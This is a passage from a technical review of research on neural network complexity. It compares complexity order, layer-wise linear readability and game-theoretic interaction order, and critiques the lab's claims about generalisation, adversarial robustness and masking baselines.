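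The table shows that adversarial training tends to lower H(Σ) in the earlier layers. This doesn't establish that lowering H(Σ) makes a network robust, since adversarial training changes many other things as well. Entropy can also fall in more than one way. Ren and colleagues show that a layer's entropy equals the sum of its units' entropies minus a term for how strongly the units depend on each other, so it is low when the units are nearly always on or nearly always off, and also when many units duplicate each other.

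Among ResNets with different values of λ, perturbations made against simple networks also worked on complex ones, but those made against complex networks did not work well on simple ones. Ren and colleagues infer that simple networks learn common knowledge, which other networks trained on the same task share. But if simple networks are harder to fool, that alone could explain why perturbations made against complex networks did not work well on them. Another experiment supports the idea of common knowledge more directly. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same λ from different starting weights, then used the lab's 2019 method to reconstruct one network's feature from the other's. Pairs of simple networks had more in common than pairs of complex ones. Both networks in a pair had the same training data, so this comparison avoids the problem with the 2021 paper's reliability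 scores, which measured agreement with much better-trained networks.

### Complexity as the depth at which a feature becomes readable

Fel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Brown University and the Université de Toulouse studied the same subject in 2024 without training imitators. They analyzed a single ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs with 78.9% accuracy. They approximate the output of its second-to-last layer as a weighted sum of 10,000 fixed directions, about five times as many as the layer has units. Each feature z is the weight on one direction, rather than the whole vector f(x).

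The complexity of z depends on how early in the network a linear map can recover it:

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_l Var(z) · R²_l

The sum runs over the n layers, and R²_l is the share of the variation in z that the best linear map from layer l can predict. For a feature with variance 1 and ten layers, K is 0.1 if R² is 0.9 at every layer, and 0.82 if R² is 0 for the first eight layers and 0.9 for the last two.

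This measure needs only linear fits and, unlike ρ(l), is not affected by differences between separately trained networks. But it describes how this particular network computes a feature, which may not be the shortest way. It also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible to read linearly. Fel and colleagues point out that K overestimates complexity when this assumption is false, as it clearly is early in training.

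The simple features they found included detectors for the colours of grass and sky, and for lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The most complex features included whiskers, insect legs, ears and curves. This differs somewhat from the 2021 pictures, in which low-order components appeared to show the object's general shape. Although the methods measure different things, the contrast is a reason not to equate "simple" with "coarse outline".

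Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between K and how late a feature became readable in the second-to-last layer. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance as its average absolute contribution to a class score. Importance had no visible relation to complexity after the first epoch, but after 90 epochs the complex features were generally less important, and the most important 1% had become simpler. Part of this relation could come from the formulas, because a feature that hardly varies gets a K near 1 whatever its R², and if its values are also small, it contributes little to any score. Fel and colleagues say the variances are typically around 1, which would limit the effect.

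Accuracy still fell noticeably when Fel and colleagues progressively removed complex features, starting with the most complex. They suggest that many features of little individual importance support the decision together. In Experiment 4, by contrast, accuracy rose when a low-order imitation replaced the feature. The two results are compatible if the value of complex features depends on the amount of training data. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on 5,000 images or fewer, while ImageNet has more than a million, enough to learn details such as an insect's leg.

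Fel and colleagues also tested robustness, but only to random noise. They added noise at three strengths to 2,000 images, drew 100 noise samples for each, and measured how much every feature's value varied. Complex features varied more. K's dependence on variance cannot explain this, because it would give a high K to features that vary little. The result agrees in direction with the lab's 2022 claim, but random noise is a much weaker test than a perturbation designed to fool the network, and a network that withstands random noise can still fail against such a perturbation.

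## Interaction order, the lab's later measure of complexity

Much of the lab's later work measures complexity by how many parts of the input act together rather than by how many layers a computation needs. If a face detector responds to eyes, nose and mouth together but not to any of them alone, part of its output comes from the combination. The lab calls such a part an *interaction*, and its *order* reflects how many input variables it involves. A variable can be a pixel, an image patch, a word or a column in a table. The lab uses two definitions of order, which can give very different results for the same network.

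### Two definitions of order

Both definitions start from a single input, such as one image, divided into n variables. Let v(T) be the network's output when the variables in the set T keep their values and *masking* replaces all the others with a fixed baseline value, such as the average colour. The output must be a single number, usually the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)).

The first definition uses a formula that John Harsanyi published in game theory in 1963. It gives every set S of variables an effect:

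I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

The order is |S|, the number of variables in the set. Take v = x₁x₂x₃, where all three inputs are 1 and masking sets an input to 0. The output is 1 only if all three are present, so

I({1,2,3}) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅) = 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 1

Every smaller set has an effect of 0, so the whole output is one interaction of order 3.

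The second definition concerns pairs. It measures how much the presence of variable j changes the effect of variable i, averaged over all sets S of m other variables:

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = average of [v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

In the pairwise definition, the order is m, the size of the context. For x₁x₂x₃, the interaction between inputs 1 and 2 is 0 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1. The product therefore has order 1 under this definition, but order 3 under the set definition.

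The two scales differ by more than this shift of two. The expression in brackets equals the sum of I over all sets made of i, j and any selection of variables from S, so a set interaction among s variables appears at every pairwise order from s − 2 upwards. If two of ten patches have a set interaction of 1 and nothing else interacts, their pairwise interaction is 1 at every order from 0 to 8. If the set instead has three patches, the pairwise interaction of any two of them rises evenly from 0 at order 0 to 1 at order 8. A strong pairwise interaction at a high order means that two variables affect each other when most of the image is visible, whether or not the rest of the image contributes.

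### Inputs instead of layers

Interaction order and complexity order are different quantities, and either can be high while the other is low. The product of n binary inputs has interaction order n, but a single ReLU unit computes it:

x₁x₂…xₙ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − n + 1)

The sum reaches n only if every input is 1, so the unit outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A repeatedly applied tent map is the opposite case. It has one input variable, so its interaction order cannot exceed 1, but a network of fixed width needs more layers to compute it as the number of applications grows. The interaction formula uses only two values of that input, the actual one and the baseline, so it misses every bend between them.

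| | Complexity order | Interaction order |
|---|---|---|
| What is split | A feature (a vector) | The network's output (one number) |
| What the order counts | Nonlinear layers | Input variables |
| Scope of a component | A function of all images | An effect in one image |
| How the parts are obtained | Differences between trained imitators | A formula applied to masked inputs |

The 2021 paper and the interaction papers take a similar approach. They split a network into parts by order, then examine which orders generalise to new data and recur in other networks. The interaction papers also cover which orders resist adversarial attacks.

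The dates and citations don't establish that one measure grew out of the other. Ren and colleagues posted the complexity preprint in June 2020. Hao Zhang and others in the lab posted *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders* in October 2020, before the complexity paper appeared at ICML. The two lines of work share authors. Mingjie Li, who co-wrote the complexity paper, also co-wrote the lab's paper on dropout, an early source of the pairwise definition. Jie Ren co-wrote *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (June 2021) and was first author of *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

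But that last paper does not cite the complexity paper, and neither do *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) or *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025). All three take their definitions from game theory. Deng et al. do cite the 2022 paper on transformation complexity, in a survey of work on what networks can express. The evidence supports a link through shared authors and questions, but not direct influence.

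### Do low orders generalise better?

Zhou and colleagues use the set definition. They trained seven-layer networks on census and TV news data, and three image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each class, they averaged the effect of every set of variables over the training examples and again over the test examples. For each order, they then measured the overlap between the two lists of averages. The overlap was usually larger at low orders, so they conclude that low-order interactions generalise better.

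Random error could produce the same pattern. The formula for I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, so errors accumulate as the order rises. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Qihan Ren (not Jie Ren), Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that independent noise of variance σ² in each output gives I(S) a noise variance of 2^|S|σ², which is 2σ² at order 1 and 256σ² at order 8. Zhou et al. show that input noise makes the variance of I(S) grow roughly exponentially with order, and they treat this as the reason high orders generalise badly. But noisier averages overlap less even when both come from the same data. Comparing two halves of the training set would show how much of the decline is unrelated to generalisation.

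A second experiment by Zhou et al. is more informative because it varies how much the networks must memorise. The researchers gave wrong labels to up to 30% of the training images, and a network can fit these labels only by memorising them. Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions.

They also trained a five-layer network to compute the product of m out of ten binary inputs. When m was low, the network usually learned the product directly. When m was high, it first learned lower-order interactions and later removed them. One ReLU unit can compute any of these products, so complexity order cannot explain the difference. Interaction order might, but a simpler possible explanation is that high-order products are rarely 1. The product of nine inputs equals 1 in only two of the 1,024 possible cases, so a network that always outputs 0 already has a very small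 error, which leaves little for training to correct.

In the lab's latest overview, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) used a better design for measuring generalisation. They split the Tiny ImageNet training images into two equal halves and trained a VGG-16 on each. An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if it is also *salient* (above a threshold) in the second and has the same sign. Generalisable interactions accounted for over 70% of the total effect at order 1 and 32.75% at order 6. This method resembles the 2021 reliability measure but doesn't use better-trained reference networks.

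The percentages lack a comparison with chance. If all ten patches of an image had salient first-order effects in both networks, random signs would make half of them match. At order 6 there are 210 possible sets. Zhang et al. found that up to about 4% of them were salient, depending on the model. If 4% were salient in each network, a given salient interaction would have only a 2% chance of a match. The 33% at order 6 could therefore be further above chance than the 70% at order 1.

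### Why middle orders look both strong and weak

The 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues follows interactions through training. It uses the set definition, but allows both AND interactions, which need all their variables, and OR interactions, which need at least one. Adding OR interactions shortens some descriptions. For example, "patch 1 or patch 2" takes three AND interactions, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, but only one OR interaction. The paper divides each output between the two types by minimising the sum of all absolute effects.

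They found two phases of training in networks for images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, most of the interaction strength is at medium orders. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions weaken and low-order ones strengthen. In the second, the network gradually learns interactions of increasing order. This second phase begins at about the time the gap between test and training loss starts to widen.

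Their theory attributes the sequence to noise that decreases during training. Noise affects high-order interactions most, so the best solution relies on low orders at first and includes higher ones later. The predicted distributions fit the measured ones well, but Ren et al. take the final interactions from the trained network and choose the noise level for each epoch that gives the best match. The theory therefore explains the sequence but doesn't predict when the second phase starts.

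Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, describe the same process as a mixture of two shapes. They propose that generalisable interactions have a *decay-shaped* distribution, strongest at low orders, and that non-generalisable ones have a *spindle-shaped* distribution, strongest at middle orders. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of trained networks, or adversarial perturbations to the images. The new interactions had a spindle-shaped distribution, as did those that the networks acquired while over-fitting.

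The spindle arises because there are more sets of middling size. Ten variables form 10 sets of size 1 but 252 sets of size 5, so if every set has a random effect of similar magnitude, the total is about 25 times as large at order 5 as at order 1. Independent errors in the outputs would produce nearly the same shape, with a peak at order 6. A spindle is therefore a sign of randomness, which could come from memorisation by the network or from noisy measurement. Cheng et al. say that their theory describes a general trend and cannot classify any individual interaction as generalisable or not.

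Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report similar results for language models in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. They tracked interactions during supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, in seven combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuning mainly removed high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects cancelled out early on, for example within the first 1,000 steps. After that, it mostly added new interactions of the same kind, while the gap between test and training loss grew. They suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. They count an interaction as generalisable if a language model with a different architecture also has it. If that second model has not had the same fine-tuning, interactions that reflect a useful new skill would also count as noise.

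Deng and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result. They measured the average absolute strength of pairwise interactions in image classifiers, language models, 3D-shape networks and networks for tabular data. On average, interactions were strong at low and high orders and weak at middle orders. They call this U-shaped pattern the *interaction bottleneck*, and it was already present by epoch 10.

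The two results are compatible because the definitions treat the number of combinations differently. The set-based papers add up effects over all sets of a given size, while the pairwise definition averages over all contexts of a given size. Both sets and contexts are most numerous at middle sizes. With twelve variables, for example, each pair has one context of size 0 and 252 of size 5, and the average of 252 unrelated random numbers is typically about one-sixteenth the size of a single one. A purely random function can therefore have strong middle orders on the set-based measure and weak ones on the pairwise measure. Zhou et al. also found more salient set interactions at middle orders, and say in a footnote that this supports the bottleneck.

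Deng et al. interpret the bottleneck as a learning difficulty. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the training signal for order m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n−2, m)

where C(n−2, m) is the number of possible contexts. One assumption is that the gradients average to zero, so the square root comes from the same cancellation as in the random function. It is unclear how much of the U-shape reflects learning and how much reflects averaging. Taken literally, the formula also predicts far too deep a dip: with 100 variables, the middle would be weaker than order 0 by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. To match real networks, Deng et al. replace n with a much smaller "effective" number, on the grounds that learned features are highly redundant.

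### Changing the order, and attacking the network

Deng et al. also trained networks to favour interactions of particular orders. They penalised confident predictions from high-order interactions to train "low-order" networks, and did the reverse to train "high-order" networks. The table gives some of their results.

| | Low-order | Normal | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
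| Loss gap, AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.761 |
| Loss gap, VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 |
| Accuracy under attack, five-layer network on census data | 42.40% | 38.22% | 7.31% |
| Accuracy under attack, five-layer network on commercial data | 29.76% | 27.01% | 22.00% |

Low-order networks had smaller gaps between test and training loss and were more accurate under attack. The loss gaps are weaker evidence because the penalty directly discourages confidence, which can lower the test loss by itself. In the experiments on tabular data, the networks' final test accuracies were close without an attack. The results under attack are therefore more convincing, since they count correct answers. However, these results come from small networks on two tabular datasets, and the advantage over normal training was only about three to five percentage points.

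The earlier claim that attacks mainly affect high orders comes from the 2021 paper on robustness by Ren and colleagues, who use the pairwise definition. They attacked normally and adversarially trained versions of six types of ImageNet classifier. In a normally trained ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while orders below 0.5n changed little. In adversarially trained networks, low and middle orders accounted for more of the attack's effect.

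The pairwise definition already makes this result likely. At order 0.05n, about 95% of the image is masked, along with about 95% of the perturbation. Ren et al. give nearly the same argument as their theoretical explanation, saying that high-order interactions have larger contexts and therefore contain more of the perturbation. But this argument would apply equally to random noise, so showing anything specific to attacks requires a comparison with random noise of the same size.

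An interaction measured at order 0.95n can come from a few image regions rather than nearly the whole image. When there are many variables, a set interaction among s of them appears in the pairwise measure at order m with a weight of about (m/n)^(s−2). For six variables, the weight is about 6% at order 0.5n and 81% at order 0.95n, so an interaction among six small regions would look like a high-order one.

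As a further test, Ren et al. erased random pixels from adversarial images and filled them with the average of the surrounding pixels, which they say mainly removes high-order interactions. Erasing 30% of the pixels restored the correct answer for 44% of the images that had fooled ResNet-18. But the averaging also smooths away some of the perturbation. The attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so many of these images probably needed only a small change to return to the correct class.

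Zhou et al. tested attacks using the set definition, which allows more direct claims about the number of variables. They measured the proportion of salient interactions in normal inputs that changed sign after an attack, and found that it rose with order. Accumulated noise could again explain some of this rise, and random perturbations would be the natural comparison.

### Masking values and computing costs

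All these measurements depend on the value that replaces a masked input. In the example v = x₁x₂x₃, masking set an input to 0, and the output was a single interaction of order 3. If masking sets an input to ½ instead, each of the eight subsets, including the empty one, has an effect of ⅛. The totals are then ⅜ at order 1, ⅜ at order 2 and ⅛ at order 3. Changing only the masking value has moved most of the output to lower orders.

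The lab has used several kinds of masking. Cheng and colleagues replace image patches with the average colour and words with a special mask token. In their overview, Zhang and colleagues mask patches inside an early layer of the network, and move the points of masked 3D parts to the centre of the object. In the fine-tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues use a vector that is meant to represent a "no-information" state. The lab has also developed a way to learn baseline values. These are reasonable attempts to find a neutral value, but the results still depend on the choice of baseline. Repeating the main experiments with several baselines would show which conclusions hold across them.

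The measured interaction also depends on the choice of output. Suppose a network starts at even odds and two patches each add 2 to the log-odds of the correct class. The patches don't interact in log-odds, but they have an interaction of −0.46 in log-probability, which the 2021 robustness paper uses.

The other problem is the amount of computation. Computing all set interactions among n variables requires 2ⁿ outputs, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about 34 million for 25. In the overview, Zhang et al. call 25 variables intractable. For one experiment they merged 25 image blocks into 13 variables. For others they used only the ten blocks with the strongest average activation and left the other 15 visible at all times, so the input with "everything masked" still includes most of the image. The pairwise measure also takes a lot of computation. Ren et al. called the amount "intolerable"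 in 2021 and estimated the measure by sampling contexts on a coarse grid.

In the fine-tuning paper, the lab replies that Shapley values require the same exponential amount of computation, and that approximation algorithms and engineering techniques have made the method practical. But using fewer variables also changes what the order means. A pattern that depends on 50 pixels has order 1 if all of them are in the same patch.

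Some researchers also object more broadly to explaining a trained network with a simpler model. In their 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's warning that inaccurate explanations of this kind can do harm in high-stakes decisions, and a critique by Ghassemi and others of their use in medicine. Ren and colleagues answer that interactions reproduce the network's output on every masked version of an input. Algebra guarantees this exact match for any function, because there are at least as many interactions as outputs to match. The more substantial finding is that a small share of the interactions can reproduce the outputs closely. In the overview, the 100 strongest of 2,048 possible interactions did so on all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997.

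Even so, two models with matching outputs need not reason in the same way. Ren et al. make this point when discussing other methods, but it also applies to their own. The single ReLU unit above adds its inputs and applies a threshold, while the interaction formula describes it as an AND of n variables. Zhang et al. accept in the overview that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible way to represent what a network does.
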